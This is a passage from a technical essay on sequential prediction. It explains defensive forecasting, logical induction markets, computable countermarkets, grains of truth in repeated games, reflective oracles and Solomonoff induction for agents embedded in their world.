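Perdomo and Recht argue that the same approach can solve most standard problems of sequential prediction. The forecaster decides how to measure success, finds a function *S* that summarizes past mistakes by that measure, and then chooses each forecast so that neither outcome can make matters worse. Perdomo and Recht describe this as bookkeeping because the forecaster only corrects past errors and needs no belief about the future.

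Two goals can easily be combined by adding their kernels, so a single method can be smoothly calibrated and also have a squared loss close to that of the best linear formula based on, say, temperature and air pressure. Another version has a total squared loss that exceeds that of the best of *N* experts by at most (ln *N*)/2, however long the forecasting continues. With 1,000 experts, this is less than 3.5.

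According to Perdomo and Recht, the bound also holds if the experts see the forecast before giving their own. This requires the experts' answers to change continuously with the forecast, as Skeptic's bets must. Without this condition the bound can fail, because an expert who applied Dawid's rule to the forecast would predict perfectly in an environment that follows the same rule.

Perdomo and Recht show that a method designed for hostile environments need not be too cautious when the data are independent random samples. Running the method through the data produces a slightly different prediction rule at each step, and choosing one of these rules at random gives nearly the same guarantee for new cases. Perdomo has also applied the approach to social events that forecasts influence.

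Their best example of what the method can't provide concerns limits rather than probabilities. Suppose a forecaster must announce a maximum temperature each day, and the actual temperature must stay within that limit on 90% of days. Defensive forecasting announces an impossibly high maximum on about nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the remaining day. This meets the target almost exactly without using any temperature measurements.

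Perdomo and Recht suggest stricter tests for this problem, which require the limits to hold equally often in different circumstances, but they don't think any test removes the basic difficulty. A guarantee of low loss compared with linear formulas is valuable only if some linear formula predicts well, which the forecaster can't know in advance. Even though the forecasts are guaranteed to meet the chosen standard, someone still has to choose a useful standard.

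## A market of traders pricing statements about its own prices

Defensive forecasting protects a forecaster from one bettor, Skeptic, whose bets change continuously with the price. The same protection works against many bettors, who can also bet on mathematical statements. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to construct computable probabilities for statements of arithmetic, and these probabilities gradually become consistent with logic.

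The uncertainty here is about facts that already follow from what someone knows. A person who knows the definition of π may have no idea whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so anyone who follows the rules of probability must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a case where such uncertainty matters in practice. Two programs can read each other's code and must each decide whether to cooperate. Waiting for a proof of what the other will do may take too long, so each program needs an estimate in the meantime.

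### Sentences as shares

In logical induction, each sentence φ is traded as a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day *n*, written *Pₙ*(φ), serves as the probability of φ.

A program called a *deductive process* runs alongside the market and slowly publishes theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might publish every theorem that has a proof of at most *n* characters from the standard axioms of arithmetic.

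A *trader* is a program that writes an order for each day, such as "buy 3 shares of φ and sell 2 shares of ψ". The amounts may depend on that day's prices and all earlier ones. A trader is *efficient* if the time it needs to write the order for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Garrabrant and colleagues use *plausible worlds* to value a trader's holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true. A plausible world on day *n* labels every sentence true or false, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and labels every theorem published so far as true. The trader's net worth can differ from one plausible world to another.

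A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the deductive process publishes the theorem, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds. The trader then gains 50 cents a day, so its profit grows without limit, though it risked only what it spent before publication.

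A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Say the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. After the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### What an unexploitable market has to get right

Many properties of good reasoning follow from this one definition. Each proof shows that if the prices lacked the property, some efficient trader could exploit them.

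Prices must converge, because if a price moved below 40 cents and above 60 cents infinitely often, for example, a trader could keep buying a share at the low price and selling it at the high one, earning at least 20 cents each time. In the limit, theorems must have a price of $1 and refutable sentences a price of $0, and the prices must obey the laws of probability.

The price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute must end up strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total, but the value of its holdings would grow without limit in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true.

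The market also has to recognize patterns before the deductive process confirms them, which is harder than getting prices right in the limit. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this in general. For each input *n*, the sentence "the output on *n* is 0, 1 or 2" may take centuries to check. Its price on day *n* still approaches $1 as *n* grows, because otherwise a trader could buy these sentences cheaply and wait for them to be proved. Similarly, if no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

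The limiting prices can also be used to predict ordinary data if the language includes symbols for unknown zeros and ones about which the axioms imply nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of any finite string is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the Solomonoff–Levin semi-measure *M* gives it. The total log loss of the limiting prices therefore exceeds that of *M* by at most a constant. This doesn't contradict Putnam's theorem, because the daily prices are computable but their limit is not.

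### A market maker for one trader

To build a logical inductor, we have to resolve a circular dependency, because traders' orders depend on today's prices, and those prices have to be chosen so that no trader profits from the orders.

The definition of a trader therefore also requires its orders to change continuously with the prices. Traders build their orders from prices and fractions using addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that can't divide by zero. A trader can't follow the rule "buy if the price is below 50 cents and otherwise sell", but it can buy a full share below 49 cents, sell a full share above 51 cents, and change its order gradually in between.

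For a single trader and a single sentence, the market maker can set the price exactly as the forecaster does against Skeptic.

With many sentences, an order for one may depend on the prices of others, so the market maker can't treat each sentence separately. It uses a rule that adjusts all the prices at once. If *T*(φ) is the number of shares of φ that the trader orders, the rule replaces each price by

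max(0, min(1, *P*(φ) + *T*(φ))).

The rule raises each price by the number of shares the trader buys, lowers it by the number the trader sells, and keeps it between 0 and 1. The rule is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some prices are left unchanged by it. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, and neither trade makes money in any world.

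Suppose a trader uses only the fact that φ and "not not φ" are equivalent. If φ is cheaper, the trader buys φ and sells the same number of shares of "not not φ", with the number equal to the price difference in dollars. If φ is more expensive, it does the reverse. The market maker has to make the two prices equal. If φ were cheaper, the trader's buying would force the price of φ to $1, which can't be the lower price.

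The market maker searches for approximate prices because Brouwer's theorem doesn't give a way to find the exact ones, which may not be fractions. It tries one finite list of fractional prices after another until it finds a list on which the trader can earn at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n* in any world. Continuity guarantees that such a list exists close to the exact solution. Over all days, the trader earns at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ..., or $1.

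### Combining every efficient trader

The market maker can handle only one trader, but a logical inductor has to resist infinitely many. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore combine these traders into a single one, which they call the trading firm.

The firm first needs a list of all efficient traders. A program can generate one by listing every pair of a program and a time limit that is polynomial in *n*. If the program in a pair exceeds its limit on some day, the firm records no order for that day. The list then contains every efficient trader and nothing else. No program can generate such a list of the programs that always give an answer, which is the obstacle behind Putnam's theorem.

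The firm gives each trader a budget of *b* dollars, because if it just added up the orders, a reckless trader's losses could cancel a clever trader's gains. It scales down any order that could take the trader's losses beyond *b* in some plausible world, and it stops a trader that has nothing left. The budget doesn't affect a trader that would never have lost that much.

Trader number *k* joins the firm on day *k*, with one copy for each whole-dollar budget, and the copy with budget *b* has weight 2^−(*k*+*b*). For example, the third trader's copy with a $2 budget has weight 1/32. With these weights, the firm can never lose more than $2. The firm can calculate its order even though there are infinitely many budgets, because on any given day all sufficiently large budgets have the same effect.

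Each day of the complete algorithm, the firm works out its order as a function of the prices, and then the market maker finds prices at which that order earns almost nothing. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profit, minus at most $2, and so would exploit the market too. But the market maker keeps the firm's total earnings below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

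This argument also limits what each trader can earn. The version of trader *k* with budget *b* makes less than 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars in total, which is $96 for the third trader with a $2 budget. For trader number 1,000 with a $1 budget, the limit is more than 10³⁰¹ dollars. The definition requires only that these amounts be finite, but an error that the thousandth trader corrects may persist in the prices for an extremely long time.

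### "My price on day *n* is below 0.8"

The market is a computer program, and arithmetic can describe what any program outputs, so some of the sentences traded on the market are about its own prices. We can use the technique from Gödel's incompleteness theorem to write, for each day *n*, a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when its price that day, *Pₙ*(χₙ), is below 0.8.

This is the same problem as the box with two lights, because a high price makes the sentence false and a low price makes it true. The table shows what one share earns at different prices on day *n*.

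| Price of χₙ | χₙ is | Profit from buying | Profit from selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | True | $0.40 | −$0.40 |
| $0.79 | True | $0.21 | −$0.21 |
| $0.80 | False | −$0.80 | $0.80 |
| $0.90 | False | −$0.90 | $0.90 |

Suppose the price is below 78 cents on infinitely many days. A trader can buy a full share whenever the price is at or below 78 cents, with the amount falling gradually to zero at 80 cents. Everything it buys will pay out, because it buys only when the sentence is true. To limit its risk, it never holds more than one share that the deductive process hasn't settled. Each full share earns at least 22 cents, so the total profit has no limit.

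If the price is above 82 cents on infinitely many days, a trader can sell by the same method and keep at least 82 cents on every full share. These arguments work for any margin, however small, so the price of χₙ on day *n* must converge to 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

The prices that converge are each day's price for that day's new sentence. The price of any particular χₙ doesn't stay at 0.8. Once day *n* is over, the truth of χₙ can be calculated, and its price eventually moves to 0 or 1.

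### How often the sentences are true

Even when the price is very close to 0.8, the sentence can be true or false, depending on which side of 0.8 the price falls. To see what determines the side, suppose a simplified market has some traders who respond steeply to the price, buying below 0.8 and selling above it, and others who always buy or always sell.

If the steady buyers have more money than the steady sellers, the orders balance at a price slightly above 0.8, so the sentence is false and the buyers lose about 80 cents a share. If the sellers have more money, the orders balance slightly below 0.8, so the sentence is true and the buyers gain about 20 cents a share. Neither group can keep winning. Gains and losses cancel when the sentence is true on a fraction *q* of the days with 0.2*q* = 0.8(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.8.

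The general theorem says this about the long run, with a qualification. Take any sequence of sentences that the axioms can settle and that an efficient program can write down. Assign each day a weight between 0 and 1, which may depend continuously on the prices, so that the weights add up to infinity. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the weighted average of price minus truth,

Σ *wᵢ* (*Pᵢ*(φᵢ) − truth of φᵢ) / Σ *wᵢ*,

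comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. If it converges at all, it converges to zero. For the sentences χₙ, this means that the share of true sentences so far returns again and again to the neighbourhood of 80%. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it stays there.

The qualification is necessary for some sequences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one in which a single unpredictable digit of π decides whether a whole block of sentences is true, and each block is ten times as long as the one before. A good reasoner prices every sentence at 50 cents. But after a block of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences so far are true, and a later block can reverse this. A logical inductor may have to price a billion sentences before it learns whether any of them is true, whereas a weather forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast.

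A stronger theorem shows that the average error does converge to zero if an efficient program can determine whether each sentence is true before the market prices the next one. The sentences χₙ meet this condition if we consider only days spaced far enough apart to recompute each day's price before the next. On those days the share of true sentences converges to 80%.

These guarantees resemble smooth calibration. A weight that jumped from 0 to 1 as the price crossed 0.8 would perfectly separate the true sentences from the false ones, but the definition of a trader excludes such weights.

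### Why traders must be continuous and slow

Suppose a trader could buy one share of χₙ whenever its price is below 0.8 and sell one share otherwise. It would make more than 20 cents at any price below 0.8 and at least 80 cents at any other price. Because it would profit at every price, no market could meet the criterion. This is Dawid's rule applied to prices, with the trader as an inspector who can distinguish prices that differ only in the last digit.

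Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as limited precision. For each trader, a small enough change in prices has no noticeable effect on its orders. They also mention that the restriction could be relaxed by letting a trader specify a range of acceptable orders at some prices. A trader who buys below 0.8 and sells above it would then have to accept, at exactly 0.8, any order between its buy and sell orders, including no order, so the market maker could set the price at 0.8.

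Continuity would not be enough if traders had unlimited time. A trader could run the market's own program in advance, find out whether the price of χₙ will be below 0.8, and then place a fixed order to buy or sell one share. This order doesn't depend on the prices, so it is continuous, and it earns at least 20 cents every time.

Traders can't do this because they have less time than the market. The algorithm takes longer than any polynomial in *n* to find its prices, as must any logical inductor that prices sentences like χₙ. If an efficient program could compute the price of χₙ, an efficient trader could use it to exploit the market. Lewis and Richardson asked Scriven who finishes calculating first. Here the predictor does, because the definition of success excludes any environment that could keep up with it. This makes the guarantee much less general than it first appears, though a guarantee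 against every computable trader is impossible.

Within these limits, the market accurately prices statements about its own prices. For sentences of the form "the price of φₙ on day *n* is between 0.6 and 0.7", the price on day *n* approaches 1 on days when the sentence is true by a clear margin, and 0 on days when it is false by a clear margin. The margin may shrink to zero over time.

A logical inductor also assigns a probability of roughly 95% or more to a sentence, conditional on that sentence's price later being above 95%. The threshold in the condition has to be gradual rather than sharp because of sentences like χₙ, such as "this sentence's price on that later day will be below 0.5". If the later price is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so its probability conditional on that price is close to zero. Conditional on the later price being extremely close to 0.5, its probability is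 about one half.

### "My price on day *n* is above 0.5"

The sentence τₙ is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is above 0.5. A high price makes it true and a low price makes it false, so either prediction is self-fulfilling.

| Price of τₙ | τₙ is | Profit from buying | Profit from selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | False | $0 | $0 |
| $0.10 | False | −$0.10 | $0.10 |
| $0.40 | False | −$0.40 | $0.40 |
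| $0.60 | True | $0.40 | −$0.40 |
| $0.90 | True | $0.10 | −$0.10 |
| $1 | True | $0 | $0 |

At 60 cents, a trader can buy and be certain of a profit. The same is true at 90 cents, though the profit is smaller, and it disappears only as the price approaches $1. Below 50 cents, a trader can profit by selling until the price approaches zero. So the price must be close to $1 whenever it is clearly above 50 cents, and close to zero whenever it is clearly below.

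Prices close to 1 make every τₙ true, and prices close to 0 make every τₙ false. Traders can't exploit the prices in either case, so the criterion doesn't favour one over the other. The prices could even be high on odd days and low on even days.

The arguments also allow prices that stay near 0.5. The prices couldn't stay at exactly 0.5, because every τₙ would then be false and a trader could profit by selling every day. They would have to fall on both sides of 0.5, so close to it that no efficient trader could tell which side a price was on, and about half the sentences would have to be true.

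In the algorithm, the market maker stops at the first list of prices that works, so the choice depends on the order in which it tries the lists. An arbitrary detail of the program can therefore determine whether τₙ is true. The newspaper forecasting a bank run can also choose among forecasts that would come true, and its choice affects the depositors. A logical inductor guarantees that its prices agree with their own consequences, but this is not evidence that the consequences are good.

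### Guarantees without a timetable

All of these theorems concern the long run, and none gives a date by which the prices become reliable. No program can calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1 if the axioms prove the sentence.

We could then decide whether the axioms prove any given sentence by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a day on which the price is lower than the program allows for a theorem. The first search succeeds if the axioms prove the sentence. Otherwise, the price settles below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide what the axioms prove, so the timetable can't be computable.

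The running time is also enormous. The market maker tests each list of prices against every combination of true and false for the sentences in the order, and just 50 sentences have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues write of "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds" and don't intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory, as an ideal that might inspire practical methods. Unlike Solomonoff's ideal, a computer could run it, but Mercier and colleagues' objection to limit-computable probabilities still applies, because nobody knows on any given day how far a price is from its limit.

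Part of the success also comes from the definition of a plausible world. Each such world obeys classical logic, so exactly one of φ and "not φ" pays $1. Traders can therefore profit whenever the two prices don't add up to $1, and over time their trades push the sum toward $1. This is a reason to think that the market works well by classical standards, but it isn't independent evidence for those standards. If both shares might pay nothing, buying the pair for less than $1 could lose money.

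### Traders who know only part of the pattern

A trader can correct a single feature of the prices and ignore everything else, whereas every component of Solomonoff's mixture has to predict the whole sequence. The trader that compares the prices of φ and "not not φ" does so without estimating whether φ is true or interpreting what it means. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons their method works.

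The advantage is clearest for a sequence whose odd terms are arbitrary and whose even terms repeat them. There may be no computable distribution that describes the whole sequence, but a trader that bets only on the even terms can profit from any prices that ignore the repetition.

In 2017 Vanessa Kosoy developed a general theory of forecasting with *incomplete models*. An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. For example, it could contain all distributions under which the even terms of a sequence repeat the odd ones. Kosoy showed that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a single forecasting method whose forecasts converge to every model on the list that contains the true distribution. The forecaster can therefore learn the regular part of an environment without a complete description of the environment, which is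 useful when the rest is more complex than the forecaster.

### Markets that defeat a given trader

The market can also be the environment, with the trader as the predictor. Svozil (2026) proves in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* that for every computable trader there is a computable sequence of prices on which that trader never makes a profit.

The proof applies Putnam's construction to trading. Every day the price moves by a fixed percentage, say 10%, in a direction that depends on the trader's position, which is found by running the trader's program on the prices so far. If the trader holds shares, the price falls. If it has sold borrowed shares, a position that profits from a fall, the price rises. If it holds nothing, a fixed convention determines the direction.

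Suppose a trader holds one share on the first day, bets on a fall on the second, and then stops trading. The prices are 100, 90, 99 and 108.9. The trader loses 10 on the first day and 9 on the second, and gains nothing afterwards.

Svozil presents the result as a reformulation of known ideas and adds the converse. If a program generates the prices and never leaves them unchanged, another trader can run it and profit every day. No price sequence makes everyone lose, since a trader who always holds shares and one who always bets on a fall can't both lose on the same day. A logical inductor can use a single sequence of prices against all efficient traders because it only has to prevent unlimited profit and can leave many traders with gains.

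The construction requires determining whether the trader's position is positive, negative or zero. This may be impossible if the trader's program only approximates the position, even if it can do so to any accuracy requested. A position known to be within a billionth of zero could still be positive, negative or zero, and more accurate approximations may never settle which.

Svozil uses this to construct a trader that no computable market of this kind can beat every day. The trader's position on day *e* depends on what the *e*th program does when given the number *e*. If that program halts after *n* steps with the answer "up" or "down", the trader bets 2⁻ⁿ shares on that answer. If the program never halts, the stake is zero. Anyone can approximate the stake by running the program for long enough, but no general method determines whether the stake is exactly zero. For any computable price sequence,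 some program on the list outputs its daily movements, and the trader bets correctly on the day with that program's number.

One correct bet needn't make the trader profitable overall. Svozil proves that a computable price sequence still exists on which the trader's total profit is never positive. If the trader never bets while prices keep rising, the always-rising sequence works. Otherwise, the price moves against the trader's first bet, which puts the total below zero. From then on, the two possible totals for the next day average out to today's negative total, so at least one of them is negative. Both are computed more and more precisely until one is certainly negative, and the price moves that way. However, this construction needs the date of the first bet, and the proof gives no general method of finding it from the trader's program.

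## Agents that predict a world containing themselves

An *embedded agent* is part of the world it models, so a full description of that world includes the agent's own predictions. If the world contains other agents, the description also includes their predictions about the first one. The true world is then usually outside the class of hypotheses the agent can learn, because an agent that averages over many possible worlds tends to need more computing power than any of them. The Solomonoff predictor has this problem with every environment that can call it.

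Game theorists met the problem in the 1990s, since the players in a game are each other's environment.

### The grain of truth

Suppose two people play the same game round after round. Each starts with a prior over the strategies the other might follow, updates it after every round, and chooses the move with the highest expected payoff. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive prior probability to the strategy the other actually follows. They called this condition a *grain of truth*.

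The grain of truth, which is the prior weight a player gives to the truth, can be tiny. If that weight is one in a million, the regret bound for mixtures implies that the player's total log loss over the whole game is at most about 20 bits more than it would be if the player predicted with the truth itself.

Finding a class of strategies in which every player has a grain of truth is much harder. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) require two things of such a class. Each player's beliefs must give nonzero probability to any strategies in the class that the others might use. The player's best response to those beliefs must also be in the class, because that is the strategy the player will use.

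A small class can meet both requirements. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One such class contains all the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects to face one of these strategies does best to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then defect forever. This strategy is also in the class, so the class contains the best replies to its own members.

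However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the example fails if we add tit for tat to the class, because the best reply is then no longer in the class. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why adding the missing best reply doesn't help. If the second player's beliefs expand to cover the first player's strategy, the second player's best reply changes. The first player's beliefs must then expand to cover the new reply, which changes the first player's strategy, and so on. We need a class that is already a fixed point of this process.

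A very large class of environments can also fail to include the one an agent is in. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, plans its actions using a mixture of all semi-computable environments. AIXI itself is not semi-computable, so when two AIXI agents interact, neither is included in the other's class.

### Two impossibility results

Matching pennies shows why it is hard for agents to predict each other. A player who maximizes expected payoff never has to randomize, because one of the two moves is always at least as good as the other. But in the only Nash equilibrium both players choose at random. Two deterministic players can't both learn to predict each other, because each would use the prediction to win and only one can win.

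John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that in games like this one, no class of strategies meets four conditions at once:

1. Each player learns to predict the other's moves.
2. The class is closed under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the moves.
3. For every randomized strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomized strategy gives at least some fixed positive probability.
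4. Each player has a nearly best reply in the class.

The conflict is easiest to see if the player who wins by matching has a deterministic best reply. By the second condition, the class also contains the strategy that always plays the opposite of this reply. The first player should learn to predict this opponent and then match its moves. But, as with the box with two lights, the opponent mismatches every time by construction, so the first player never learns to predict it.

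In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle by adding a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. A rational player randomizes only between moves with exactly equal expected payoffs, and such ties now have probability zero. So nobody randomizes, and the players can't both predict correctly and act rationally on their predictions. Foster and Young concluded that with probability 1 the players don't learn to predict each other and don't reach a Nash equilibrium.

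### An oracle that can answer at random

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether a program halts, but it can't do this for programs that consult the oracle itself.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle without this limitation. A query consists of a program *M*, which may toss coins and consult the oracle, and a fraction *p* between 0 and 1. Assume for now that *M* always halts with output 0 or 1. The query asks whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules for every query:

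- If *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the answer is always yes.
- If *M* outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, the answer is always no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, at random and with any odds.

An oracle uses fresh randomness for each answer, even if a program repeats the same query. Its probability of answering yes to each query therefore describes it completely.

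The third rule makes such an oracle possible. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 1 only if the answer is no. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.) If the oracle answers yes with probability *a*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *a*.

If 1 − *a* is above one half, the oracle must always answer yes. Then *a* = 1 and the program never outputs 1, which is a contradiction. If 1 − *a* is below one half, the oracle must always answer no. Then *a* = 0 and the program always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction. So *a* must be 1/2, which means the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability and the program outputs 1 half the time.

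The same reasoning works for other programs that ask about themselves.

| What the program does | Probability that it outputs 1 | Possible values of *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about 1/2 and does the opposite | 1 − *a* | 1/2 |
| Asks about 0.8 and does the opposite | 1 − *a* | 0.2 |
| Asks about 1/2 twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are no | (1 − *a*)² | About 0.29 |
| Asks about 1/2 and outputs 1 if the answer is yes | *a* | 0, 1/2 or 1 |

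The program in the second row outputs 1 with probability 0.8, much as the market's price for the sentence "my price is below 0.8" converges to 0.8. In the third row, the program repeats its query to check whether the oracle is randomizing, but this only changes the odds that the oracle has to use. The last row has three solutions, so the definition doesn't determine the oracle's answers uniquely.

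Some programs may run forever instead of giving an output. For these, the oracle behaves as if it had divided the probability of running forever between outputs 0 and 1. It answers yes for every *p* below some number *q* and no for every *p* above it, where *q* is at least the probability of output 1 and at most 1 minus the probability of output 0. A program can find *q* to any precision by asking about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. The oracle therefore provides a complete forecast for every program, including those that never give an output.

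### Why such an oracle exists

For one program and one query, a graph is enough to prove that a consistent answer exists. The horizontal axis shows the probability *a* of answering yes, and the vertical axis shows the value of *a* that the rules require. For the program that does the opposite, the required value is 1 when *a* is below one half and 0 when *a* is above it. At exactly one half, the rules allow any value from 0 to 1, so a vertical line joins the two halves. The graph for Dawid's rainmaker was the same but lacked this line, so the diagonal passed through the gap. Here the diagonal has to cross the line, and the crossing point is the consistent answer.

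Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to many dimensions. It resembles Brouwer's theorem but also covers rules that allow a range of values at some points. Fallenstein and colleagues apply an infinite-dimensional version to two infinite lists, one with the oracle's probability of answering yes to each query and the other with each program's probability of outputting 1.

The entries in the second list must be consistent at every step of a computation. If a program is about to toss a fair coin, its entry must be the average of the entries for the two programs it could become. If it is about to consult the oracle, the average is weighted, with weights from the first list. The first list must in turn follow the three rules for answering. The theorem guarantees that some pair of lists satisfies all these requirements, but it doesn't show how to find one.

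Leike and colleagues found a search that approaches such an oracle. They put all queries in order. A candidate at stage *k* gives each of the first *k* queries a probability of being answered yes, and each probability is a multiple of 1/2*ᵏ*. To check a candidate, the search runs the programs in these queries for *k* steps each and rejects the candidate if any of its answers is already wrong. It then looks for a candidate at the next stage that covers one more query and changes the earlier probabilities only slightly. If it can't find one, it backtracks.

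Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the search can return to it only finitely often. The search can't run out of candidates, because rounding the probabilities of a true reflective oracle gives an acceptable candidate at every stage. The probabilities for each query therefore converge, and their limits form a reflective oracle. This makes the oracle limit-computable, like the Solomonoff predictor's forecasts.

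However, no program can compute a reflective oracle's probabilities outright. If one could, we could write a program P that calculates, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers yes when asked whether P outputs 1 with probability above one half. P then outputs 0 if this estimate is above one half, and 1 otherwise. P never tosses a coin or consults the oracle, so its output is certain, and the oracle must answer correctly with certainty. The estimate is accurate enough to tell a certain yes from a certain no, so P always makes the oracle's answer wrong, which is a contradiction.

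The oracle's guarantee therefore covers only programs that have to query it for answers. A forecaster who randomizes has a stronger guarantee, because the rainmaker can't prevent calibration even if he knows the probability that each forecast will be chosen.

### Players who consult the same oracle

With a reflective oracle, a player can find its best move with one query. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and moves 0 and 1 have expected payoffs *u*₀ and *u*₁. Fallenstein and colleagues write a program that outputs 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2, which is above one half exactly when move 1 is better. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and makes move 1 if the answer is yes. If the moves are equally good, the oracle may answer at random.

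In matching pennies, let heads be move 1. Let *s* be the probability that the player who wins by matching plays heads, and *t* the probability that the other player does. The first player's program then outputs 1 with probability *t*, and the second player's with probability 1 − *s*. If *t* were above one half, the first player would always play heads, so the second would always play tails, which would make *t* zero. If *t* were below one half, the same argument would make it 1. So *t* is one half, and similar reasoning shows that *s* is too, with all the randomness coming from the oracle.

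Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium. They also prove the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the players play it.

These players know each other's programs. To model players who have to learn, Wyeth and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including every computable strategy. They prove that this class contains both a mixture of all its strategies and the best reply to that mixture. The players therefore have a grain of truth, so by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem they come close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game whose payoffs they know.

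Leike and colleagues announced this conclusion in 2016, assuming that all players know the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, supply the missing proof and show that the assumption is unnecessary.

The class avoids Nachbar's theorem because it violates the third condition. This follows from the same diagonal argument that usually rules out such a class. If all the programs are numbered, a strategy can query the oracle in round *n* for the move the *n*th program is more likely to make, and then make the other one. If the *n*th program is deterministic, this strategy has zero probability of making the same move in round *n*. So every deterministic strategy in the class makes at least one move that this strategy would not make in the same round.

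Wyeth and colleagues' answer to Foster and Young is less satisfying. They point out that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as changes to the payoffs. They add that the oracle can make the two moves exactly equal in value, because the players' beliefs depend on how it chooses to complete the forecasts of programs that never answer. This reply is valid, but it requires the oracle to tune everyone's beliefs to produce exact ties, and nothing in an ordinary game would do that for human players.

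The players can also fail if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players in matching pennies whose priors give high probability to a disaster if they leave a fixed routine. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second would gain by switching to tails whenever the first plays heads, but the risk of disaster under its prior keeps it from trying, even though that prior includes the truth.

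*Thompson sampling* solves this problem by adding exploration. The player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player does this, the probability that each is nearly best responding approaches 1, even if the players don't know the game. The players still don't learn what would happen in situations that never arise, so their plans for those situations may be poor.

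### Solomonoff induction with reflective oracles

A predictor that takes no actions can use the same oracle. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a mixture of all forecasters that are programs with access to a fixed reflective oracle, with more weight on shorter programs. The oracle completes the forecasts of programs that never answer, so they are no longer an obstacle. The mixture is then itself a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class of forecasters it mixes.

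Putnam's construction, in which the environment contradicts the predictor, seems to rule this out. Suppose the environment queries the oracle in every round on whether the predictor's forecast for 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. This environment is a program with access to the oracle, so the mixture includes it. If its weight is 1/1,024, the predictor can lose at most 10 bits more than a forecaster who knows the environment's program.

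Whenever the forecast is not exactly one half, the environment's next term is certain, and the predictor gives it a probability below one half, for a log loss of more than one bit. The expected number of such rounds is therefore at most ten. In all other rounds, the forecast is exactly one half and the oracle answers at random, with odds that become even in the long run. The environment then behaves like a series of fair coin tosses, for which one half is the correct forecast.

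The environment fails to contradict the predictor because it can't detect when the forecast is exactly one half. It can compute the forecast to any number of decimal places, but if all those digits match one half, it still can't determine whether the forecast is above, below or equal to one half.

Kusum also proves that the predictor learns the regular part of a sequence whose other terms are arbitrary. Suppose a program computes lower and upper limits on the probability that the next term is 1, given the terms so far. For example, if every term in an even position repeats the one before it, both limits equal the previous term in even positions, and they are 0 and 1 in odd positions. If the process that generates the data respects the limits, the forecasts converge to the permitted range with probability 1.

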